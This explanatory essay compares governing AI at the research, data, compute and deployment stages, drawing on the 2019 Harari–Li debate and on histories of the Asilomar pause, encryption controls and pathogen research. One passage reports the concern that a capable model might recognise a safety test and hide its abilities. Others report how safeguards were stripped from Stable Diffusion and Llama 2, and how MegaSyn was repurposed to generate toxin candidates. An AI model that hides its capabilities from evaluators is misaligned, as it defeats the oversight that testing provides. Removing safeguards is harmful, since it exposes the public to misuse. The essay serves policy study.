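# Governing AI through research directions, data or deployment

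## The question and the stages at which AI can be governed

AI governance is the laws, company rules and research policies through which people try to keep the benefits of artificial intelligence and limit its harms. People in the field have long disagreed about at what stage these rules should apply. Governments and developers can steer research so that scientists study and build safer things. They can restrict the data from which AI systems learn. Or they can leave both alone and control who may use a finished system, and for what.

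In April 2019 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li discussed these choices at Stanford University. Nicholas Thompson, then editor in chief of WIRED, moderated the discussion and published the transcript as *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?* It is a useful starting point because Harari's main answer was data and Li's was research.

### Harari's formula and Li's reply

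Harari expressed the danger as a formula, B × C × D = HH, in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data gives the ability to "hack humans". He defined hacking as creating an algorithm that understands a person better than the person does, and can therefore manipulate, enhance or replace that person. The algorithm only has to make fewer mistakes about people than they make about themselves. Harari realised that he was gay only at 21, and he thought that even a very stupid AI would have noticed years earlier. Li was "not so sure". Harari worried that an advertiser or a government might learn that a teenager was gay before the teenager did.

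Someone in the audience asked Harari how to avoid dictatorships that run on AI. He said that nobody will stop research in biology or in computer science and AI, which leaves data. He called data very difficult to regulate "but still the easiest". He didn't explain why he passed over computing power, the remaining factor in his own formula.

Harari (2018) argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that societies know how to regulate land and machines, but that data is harder to regulate because it is "everywhere and nowhere at the same time" and anyone can make as many copies as they like. Machine learning also works better with more information, so a government that ignored privacy and pooled everything about a billion people would get much better algorithms than one that held partial records on a million. Harari thinks democracies did well in the twentieth century because they spread information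 and decisions among many people, and that AI could turn that strength into a handicap. He wants rules on data ownership to keep data from becoming concentrated in too few hands.

Li accepted that the danger was real but thought the discussion assumed a far more powerful AI than anyone had. She thought bias, privacy and jobs needed attention first. Her proposals came from the programme of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which she co-directed and which had opened the month before. In response to Harari's worry about data, she proposed that engineers work on AI that needs less of it. She also wanted them to work on explainable AI, whose reasons for a decision people can inspect, because that would make it harder to use for manipulation. Li wanted economists, lawyers, philosophers and others to study AI alongside the engineers, and she wanted AI designed to enhance people's abilities.

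Harari doubted that explanations would help much. If a bank's AI refused someone a loan, the true explanation might be a statistical analysis of 2,517 data points, one of them being that people who apply on a Monday are very slightly less likely to repay. No customer could do anything with that. Li replied that scientists have always had to find better ways of communicating complicated results, and that patients already manage to understand their blood tests with a doctor's help. To the worry that explainable systems might perform worse, she answered that seat belts also make driving slightly less efficient, and society accepted that. Thompson then raised the problem that a country making such a choice alone may fall behind a rival that skips the ethics classes and just builds. Harari saw no remedy except global cooperation, which he expected to fail.

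Harari's proposals covered design as well as data. He asked engineers for tools that inherently work better in a decentralised system than in a centralised one, which he called the best defence of democracy, though he admitted that he had no idea how to build them. He also asked for an AI "sidekick", a personal assistant that belongs to its user, monitors everything the user does, and uses what it learns to protect the user from manipulation by other AIs. Li told him that researchers were already moving in that direction, but wondered who would answer for the sidekick's actions. She also looked beyond design, crediting rules, laws and international collaboration with keeping earlier technologies from doing far worse damage. Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019), the institute's own account of the evening, describes "two sharply different ways" of looking at AI's future,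 but Harari and Li differed more in emphasis than in principle on what to do about it.

### The life of an AI system

Each step in making an AI system gives regulators something different to act on, though neither speaker said much about these steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring the system after release. Research comes before all six.

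At the research stage, scientists work out new methods and publish them. The mildest intervention is for funders to support particular work, such as research on explainability. Journals and conferences can go further and require authors to consider how others might misuse their results. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, mention secrecy orders on patents for extreme cases, though they regard limits on access to algorithmic insights as a blunt tool.

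**Inputs.** A developer then needs data and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Compute comes from specialised chips and the software and infrastructure around them. A simple way to control data is to filter it. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2 so that the model would be worse at producing them. For compute, *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

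**Training.** Pretraining is the first and largest stage. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run through billions or trillions of examples, and the model gradually picks up patterns. What it has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. It can take very little. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger ones. Developers also use this later stage for safety. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes teaching models to refuse harmful requests. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

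**Testing inside the company.** Before release, staff and invited outsiders can measure the model's dangerous capabilities and, in what is called red teaming, act as attackers to look for ways to misuse it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about systems that a company uses only internally, and most obligations begin when it offers them to outsiders. Yet employees may already be using the new model for important work, with more privileges than any customer would get.

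**Release.** The company now decides how much access to give to the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests, which allows it to log what they do, filter the answers and close accounts. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers and small firms gain a lot from open weights, but the maker can never recall such a model, and users can strip out its safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code turned off the safety filter. One intervention at this stage is to limit a model's most dangerous abilities to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

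At the **use** stage, a provider can watch for accounts that keep asking for harmful material and restrict them. It sees more than at any earlier stage because it can judge actual requests in context. But inspecting every query intrudes on customers' privacy in a way that inspecting a training run does not, and it doesn't cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

AI is difficult to govern at all of these stages because it is dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve good or bad ends. A system that writes working software can also help to write malware. Anderljung and Hazell describe a case from 2021 in which two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier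 than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn with public data and software, so an identity check at a cloud company or a rule on commercial release would not have caught this. Making the toxins, however, takes chemicals and equipment, which governments can and do control.

### How the question has widened

In 2018 Harari feared AI because it would "probably always obey its human masters". If the danger is a tyrant or a corporation with an obedient machine, then denying the machine information about people is a sensible defence. By October 2026, in The Nerve's conversation *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, he was describing AIs as "agents, not tools", able to make decisions by themselves. Rules about who owns personal data do not obviously help against that danger. This change in the danger also changes the meaning of both answers from 2019.

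Harari used "data" to mean information about people, but in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) mean information about viruses. They fear that someone will train a biological AI model on this data and use it to design a more dangerous pathogen. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, tiers of access that leave the vast majority of biological data completely open. They argue that because computing power and code are widely available, data may be among the best places left to intervene. They also borrow methods from privacy protection, such as secure facilities where approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking copies away. But keeping viral data from a model would do nothing for the teenager in Harari's story, and a privacy law does nothing about viruses, so evidence for one kind of data control is not evidence for the other.

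The design stage also covers more now than it did in 2019. Li's list that year was mostly about making AI understandable, useful to people and able to learn from less data. Developers now also have to make models behave as intended, a problem the field calls alignment. They mostly work on it after pretraining, which some researchers think is too late. According to Stanford HAI, Li's institute, senior fellow Yejin Choi asked at Davos in January 2026 whether an AI could learn human values "from the get-go" instead of learning from the whole internet and being patched afterwards.

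Controls on deployment have become a third answer. Harari took it up in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he demanded rigorous safety checks before companies release powerful AI tools, and an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee them. The first rule he wanted would require every AI to disclose that it is an AI. Li also moved towards oversight of finished systems. She co-led the California working group for which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The California State Senate describes its approach as "trust, but verify".

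In 2019 Harari started from the premise that nobody would stop AI research. He still does not want to stop it, but he now urges developers to change its direction, by putting existing systems to work in medicine and transport instead of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### What would count as evidence

Anyone arguing for acting at one stage rather than another has to show how much harm the measure prevents, how much benefit it destroys, whether anyone can carry it out, and how long it keeps working. Anderljung and Hazell combine harm and benefit in what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is the product of two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm of misuses with the total value of legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio compares how hard the measure hits misuses with how hard it hits legitimate uses. In an invented example, a model has one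 misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 0.5. A filter blocks 90% of misuses and, by mistake, 3% of legitimate uses, so the targetedness ratio is 30. The product is 15, meaning the filter prevents fifteen times as much harm as it destroys benefit. If it wrongly blocked 60% of legitimate uses, the product would fall to 0.75 and the filter would do more harm than good. Precision can therefore matter as much as the size of the danger, but it is hard to achieve early in a system's life. In biology, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), nobody can pick out in advance the few data points whose removal would block risky predictions and spare useful ones, so developers would have to leave out large amounts of data.

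The formula leaves out feasibility and time. Neither data controls nor deployment controls have much of an advantage in feasibility. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for an indicator that includes data governance. The controls also differ in how long they last. A filter on a company's own servers works for as long as the company maintains it, while a restriction on a dataset weakens once the first copy leaks. Policymakers also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed.

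## Theoretical arguments about where to act

### What the formula implies

Harari multiplied his three factors, so cutting any of them by the same proportion has the same effect. If biological knowledge, computing power and data are 2, 10 and 5 in arbitrary units, the ability to hack humans is 100, and halving any one factor reduces it to 50. Cutting a factor to zero would end the danger, but nobody proposes to abolish all data about people, or all computers. The formula is therefore no reason to single out data. Harari does so because he separately judges data the easiest of the three to regulate, which depends on what would be lost by cutting it, whether anyone can enforce the cut and how long it lasts.

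How long a restriction lasts matters because the factors grow. In Thompson's transcript, Harari places the danger at "a critical threshold", the point at which an algorithm knows people better than they know themselves. Restricting one factor delays the point at which the product crosses that threshold. If, for illustration, compute grows fourfold a year while biological knowledge and data stay constant, the product doubles every six months. A law that halves the available data once would then delay the crossing by six months. More generally, if the product grows by a factor of g each year, dividing it by k delays the crossing by log k ÷ log g years. In the same example, removing 90% of the data (k = 10) would delay it by about twenty months. To hold the product level indefinitely, regulators would have to remove three quarters of the remaining data every year.

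Fourfold annual growth in compute is close to the real figure for large language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put growth in pretraining compute at fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth since 2020 for the compute used to train frontier models. At the fivefold rate, halving the data would cause a delay of just over five months.

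Limiting growth delays reaching a threshold for longer than a one-off cut does. If the threshold is 16 times today's level, fourfold annual growth reaches it in two years. Halving the data once extends that to two and a half years, while limiting compute to doubling each year extends it to four. The difference grows as the threshold gets further away. By this reasoning, compute seems a better target than data because it is the fastest-growing factor.

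### When compute can replace data

All of this assumes that the inputs literally multiply, and there is no strong reason to assume that. The effect of cutting one input depends on how easily another can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is zero if two inputs work only in fixed proportions, one if they combine as in Harari's product, and infinite if either can fully replace the other. In the table, compute starts at 16 units and grows fourfold a year, while data is cut from 4 units to 2.

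| How compute and data combine | Result before | Result after halving data | Time until compute growth makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either replaces the other (sum) | 20 | 18 | About 1 month |
| They multiply (product) | 64 | 32 | 6 months |
| Fixed proportions (the smaller one counts) | 4 | 2 | Never |

In the last row, halving compute instead of data would achieve nothing, because 8 units would still be more than can be used with the available data. A regulator should therefore limit the scarce input when inputs can't replace each other. A limit on data alone is hardly worth imposing if other inputs can make up for it.

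Language models fall somewhere in between. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and described their error with a sum:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its size, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Making the model larger shrinks only the first term, so a shortage of data limits how far the error can fall. But returns also diminish. If β were 0.3, an illustrative value, halving the data would raise the second term by about 23%, whereas in Harari's formula it would halve the whole result.

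Developers with plenty of compute can lower that floor in two ways. One is to get more out of the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, with no limit on compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first, then made things worse as the model fitted its examples too closely. A penalty on large weights, up to 30 times stronger than usual, fixed this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with infinite compute. By that estimate, a developer with plenty of compute could largely make up for a rule that halved its data, but not for one that removed nine tenths of it. The experiments were small, though their fitted trend predicts similar savings with more data.

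The other way is to have existing models write new training text, known as synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found that training on a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone, given enough data. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and training only on model-written textbooks gave clearly worse results. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They came within five percentage points of a similar-sized Alibaba model on multiple-choice tests after training on far less text, but they lagged well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

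Another theoretical worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually drift away from the real distribution of data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews one proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress, and another that developers can keep the drift within bounds if they add synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it. The practical evidence is milder than the first proof suggests. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text, but saw the predicted pattern in mixtures with model-written textbooks.

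For a regulator, the source of the synthetic text matters more than its quality. The Wikipedia experiment needed real articles to start from and stronger models to do the writing. A model can restate an article a hundred times, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made or tell us what a particular teenager did last night. Limits on the volume of text are therefore the easiest to get around with compute. Limits on particular facts about the world hold up better, at least until someone trains a model on those facts and lets others copy its output.

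Li's and Harari's answers also conflict here. If engineers succeed in building AI that needs less data, companies have less reason to collect it, as Li hoped. But a small leaked dataset also becomes more useful, so a rule restricting data has to be stricter to have the same effect.

It is less clear whether a shortage of compute would stall AI companies or just push them towards better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research effort at 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero. Their data covered four firms over a few years, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

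### Which inputs governments can control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of the inputs. It rates each on whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can exclude others from it, whether it can be counted, and whether only a few suppliers make it.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
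|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute scores high throughout because it is physical. A large AI data centre holds tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. While one customer uses a chip, nobody else can. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Controls can also leave ordinary computers alone, since only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are information. Their owner can keep them private before publication, but afterwards anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The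 US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Li said at Stanford that a basic AI paper written there in one week spreads easily around the world through online archives.

Harari therefore had a point about research, but his ranking of the other two factors looks wrong. Data is harder to find and to withhold than compute, and it comes from far more sources. He may have passed over compute because few people in 2019 thought of regulating it.

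Controls on compute would still do little about the danger Harari described. They affect models that need enormous amounts of compute, and he said that "even a very stupid AI" could have worked out that he was gay. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls have this limit for specialised models in general. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-4. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the compute threshold for reporting a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models. The compute needed for any given ability also keeps falling as algorithms improve. Removing the safeguards from an existing model takes almost no compute, and one team did this to Meta's Llama 2 with a single chip and $200.

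Sastry and colleagues also warn that an authority that controls large concentrations of compute could use it to suppress dissent or entrench an authoritarian government. This danger should worry Harari in particular, because he wanted to regulate data to prevent that kind of concentration of power.

His claim holds up better for new, unpublished laboratory data. Measuring how changes to a virus affect its spread takes trained staff, equipment and money, so few laboratories can do it. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Until a laboratory publishes its new measurements, they share much of what makes compute governable. There are few producers, funders know who they are, and the results are in one place. That is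 why the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels has separate rules for newly created pathogen data. This advantage ends with the first public copy, so the argument supports deciding about access before publication but gives little reason to withdraw old datasets.

A weaker version of this argument applies to data about people. Most of what companies know about their users already exists in many copies. But Harari also feared sensors that would "collect data directly from our hearts and from our brains", and nobody yet holds that information about most people. A limit on new kinds of collection therefore has a better chance of working than a rule about records that have circulated for years.

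### The case for acting early

Scarcity before publication is one instance of a wider argument for early action, based on David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, industries and habits have grown around it and change has become difficult. Anders Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that those with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most. The dilemma favours early measures that can be corrected later, but it doesn't show that early action is right, because those who act early don't know what the technology will do. For example, offering a model through its own servers first lets a company change its mind later, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

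Safety engineers have a more direct reason to start early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the ranking used in industries such as nuclear power. Engineers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. Guards fail, people get round them, and users ignore instructions, but removing a hazard from the design avoids these problems. Sandberg illustrates the trouble with late additions using the coded locks that the US introduced for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented the locks, installed them slowly and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

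For AI, the nearest thing to safe design is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, while training a finished model to refuse requests is more like adding a guard. Ziosi and colleagues think the engineers' ranking carries over only partly. Filters are expensive and make mistakes, and they work poorly on text in many languages and on material that is harmful only in context. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model from learning a complicated field of science, but that it works less well against simple tendencies such as abusive language. Much of the knowledge that makes a model dangerous in biology also makes it useful there, so filtering it out makes the model less useful too. The ranking helps most when the hazardous knowledge is a small, separable part of the knowledge the model needs.

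Differential technology development is a way to act early without stopping research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival and applied it to AI in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2022, Sandberg and four colleagues turned it into a principle that funders and regulators should speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Bostrom also suggested that as long as science continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. This is close to Harari's premise that research won't stop, but it leads to a different conclusion, that people can still change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Harari skipped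 this possibility when he moved from "we can't stop research" to "we must regulate data". The short delays that his formula allows could also help change the order, because six months may be enough to get a vaccine or a software repair out first.

Sandberg sorts the protective technologies into three kinds:

- **Safety technologies** modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant.
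- **Defensive technologies** leave it as it is and reduce the damage. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would protect people whether the next outbreak came from nature, an accident or an attacker.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

Li's proposals fit this scheme reasonably well. Explainable AI is a safety technology, and AI that needs less data is a substitute for AI that relies on surveillance. Harari's sidekick would be a defensive technology, at least if it kept serving its user's interests.

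The approach also needs less agreement than a ban. Suppose 20 laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bostrom and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps protective technologies. If each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of recognizing the value of a new vaccine method, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will fund it.

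The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which research will turn out to be safe. Sandberg himself gives some of the best examples. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. More recently, two researchers reversed MegaSyn's toxicity score, a safety feature, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it.

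Sandberg replies that people often fail to predict a technology's dangers, but not always. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. The risk of making a dangerous virus more transmissible is also obvious in advance. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when a technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Sandberg concedes that prediction works badly for general-purpose technologies, which include AI.

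The reply is good enough for narrow protective tools but not for AI research as a whole. Sandberg borrows three tests for when a technical fix is likely to work: it acts directly on the cause of the problem, people agree on how to tell whether it worked, and researchers are improving something that already exists. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA passes all three. Harari's wish for tools that favour democracy over dictatorship fails at least two, since people disagree about what would count as success and Harari admitted that he didn't know how to build such tools. Explainable AI falls in between, because the research exists but Harari and Li could not agree on whether a correct list of 2,517 reasons would explain anything.

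### The case for regulating uses

If the effects of research are hard to foresee, lawmakers can wait and regulate how people use it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued for regulating applications and leaving the technology alone in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers responsible for the bomb, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Li opposed the same bill, arguing that no developer can predict every use of a model and that making the original developer liable for misuse would hurt open-source and university research.

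Governments regulate most industries by restricting the sale of products that fail to meet specifications and holding manufacturers liable for the harm their products do. Regulating the use of AI in the same way is also precise, because an official who looks at an actual use knows far more than one who looks at a dataset. Thompson asked at Stanford whether a bank's AI should take account of sex if the records showed that women were more likely to repay their loans. Harari answered that no single rule fits every case. A lender can reasonably be told to ignore sex, but a hospital's AI needs it to treat patients well, so deleting sex from all training data to fix the bank's problem would harm the hospital's patients. For bias, unfair refusals and most of the other problems that worried Li in 2019, regulating use is the better approach.

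Regulating deployment depends on finding harmful uses and being able to put things right afterwards. Sastry and colleagues expect deployment rules to be part of any regulatory system, but think they cannot prevent the gravest harms by themselves. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a regulator can't find every copy. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and thieves can steal a closed one. Regulators can't detect a single user running a downloaded model, but they can reach the largest services, which need thousands of chips in known data centres. They could require cloud companies to ask for safety audits before renting out that much capacity.

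How much harm a model causes may also depend little on how much it is used. One person who designs a new pathogen with a small model needs to succeed only once, and the design can then spread without AI. Liability doesn't help much either, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Some harm may occur before there is any release to regulate. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that a company may discover how dangerous a model is only after making it, when someone could already steal it or release it by accident. It adds that tests before release can miss abilities that appear only when users give the model new tools or further training, and that a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. It proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development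 starts. This proposal also faces the problem of foresight, since someone would have to know in advance which systems are dangerous.

Ng and his critics are mostly thinking of different harms. A biased loan decision is visible to the person it affects, a court can reverse it, and a regulator who learns from the first thousand cases can prevent the next million. Waiting does little harm there, and regulators learn a lot from it. When a single success would do irreversible harm, nothing regulators learned from the first case would make up for it. Ng's motor comparison suits the first kind of harm. For the second kind, governments already control ingredients as well as finished products, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals used to make nerve agents.

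### The race argument

Every measure so far rests on the assumption that a country can adopt it without serious disadvantage. Thompson worried at Stanford that a careful Country A would fall behind a careless Country B. If that happens, A's caution may only put B in charge.

Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each country then scores higher by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Harari thought that AI would be worse than the nuclear arms race in this respect, because countries have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 but would use AI every day. He also noted that almost 200 countries have a stake in the outcome, so an agreement between the US and China would not settle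 it. Companies face the same pressure. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Uber engineers working on a self-driving car disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors, and in 2018 the car killed a pedestrian.

The result depends on how much a country loses by being careful alone. If it got 2 points instead of 0, it would do better to stay careful even against a careless rival. The race argument is therefore strongest against measures that slow a country's whole AI industry and work only if other countries join in. A national pause on AI research is the clearest example, followed by a cap on the compute that domestic companies may use. The argument also applies to broad limits on training data, because they would give up the advantage that Harari saw in pooling everyone's records. Diminishing returns to data make that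 advantage smaller than his formula implies.

Narrower measures weaken a country's competitive position much less. A country that keeps a few virus datasets from AI developers gives up almost nothing, although a rival that publishes similar data can undo the protection. Rules on domestic use apply to both foreign and domestic sellers, and they don't prevent a company from developing a better model. Compute is different because a country that controls the supply of chips can try to slow its rival instead of itself, as the US has done with export controls. Sastry and colleagues warn that this also gives the rival a reason to build its own supply chain, which would end that control.

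The case for protective technologies is the strongest because they depend least on other countries' cooperation. A vaccine protects Country A whatever Country B does. If a safer substitute also becomes cheaper, as solar power did, even a careless country will want it. Sandberg cautions that the approach fails when countries or companies see the contest as zero-sum, because they will then resist spending any money on safety instead of capability. But the rapid spread of research that Li describes helps this approach. If Country A publishes a good method for making AI explainable, Country B can use it the following week, and probably will if the method doesn't make its systems any slower.

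## Historical attempts to restrict research

Harari's case for regulating data rested on the premise that nobody would stop research. People who call limits on research impractical may mean that nobody could enforce them, that they would destroy too many benefits, or that governments would never agree to them. Each claim needs its own evidence. A funding ban may be easy to enforce and still keep scientists from finding a cure, while too few governments may sign a treaty that inspectors could enforce. Scientists and governments have tried to restrict research often enough since the 1970s to test all three claims.

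### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg spoke about combining DNA from a bacterial virus and a monkey tumour virus. About eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects until midnight. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists worried that nobody could predict how such combinations would behave, especially those containing genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or material from cancer viruses. Others worried more about the effects of precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress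 against cancer, and that scientists who believed in that mission should accept some risk.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had assessed them. No law backed the request, which relied on reputation and on how few laboratories could do the work. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and ended the seven-month pause. In its place the participants adopted two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. They also defined four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* calls the meeting's most significant outcome. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants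 in 1976. The feared outbreaks did not occur, NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made with the technique.

Western researchers seem to have kept to the pause, but Soviet scientists, whose government was building a secret biological weapons programme, did not. Even in the West the pause restricted little, since it covered only a few kinds of experiment and everyone expected it to end soon. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on a short delay and use it to write safety rules, but weak evidence that they could hold back a whole field. A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 produced a call for similar controls on biological data.

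### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the US government had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography. It had classed encryption as a munition since 1954, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and a team at MIT soon turned the idea into the RSA algorithm. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned a professional society of engineers that presenting such work to foreigners could break the arms export law. Researchers presented it anyway, and the agency resorted to asking them to submit papers voluntarily before publication.

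Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered the main ideas behind public-key encryption by 1974. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but the secrecy delayed public knowledge of the ideas by only a few years because American researchers discovered them independently.

The US restrictions on encryption products lasted much longer. American companies had to sell weakened versions of their software abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP free on the internet, and campaigners printed algorithms on T-shirts. The Clinton administration then proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given phones strong encryption but let police decrypt calls with a court order. Technology companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government dropped it in 1996. In 2000 it lifted most of the remaining export limits.

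The restrictions on encryption were impractical. The method was short enough to print on a T-shirt, so nobody could stop it from spreading. Weak encryption cost companies sales and left their customers less secure. Once banks and online shops depended on strong encryption, political opinion also turned against the controls. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of four technologies, Vermeer (2024) advises caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI that is easy to obtain but may be very dangerous.

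### Dangerous pathogens

Governments have had more success in biology. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments and later extended it to a year. But officials found no workable way to give the full methods only to scientists who needed them. The board changed its advice, and both papers had appeared in full by June 2012.

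In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Laboratories could legally continue the work with other money, but doing so put their future grants at risk. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case.

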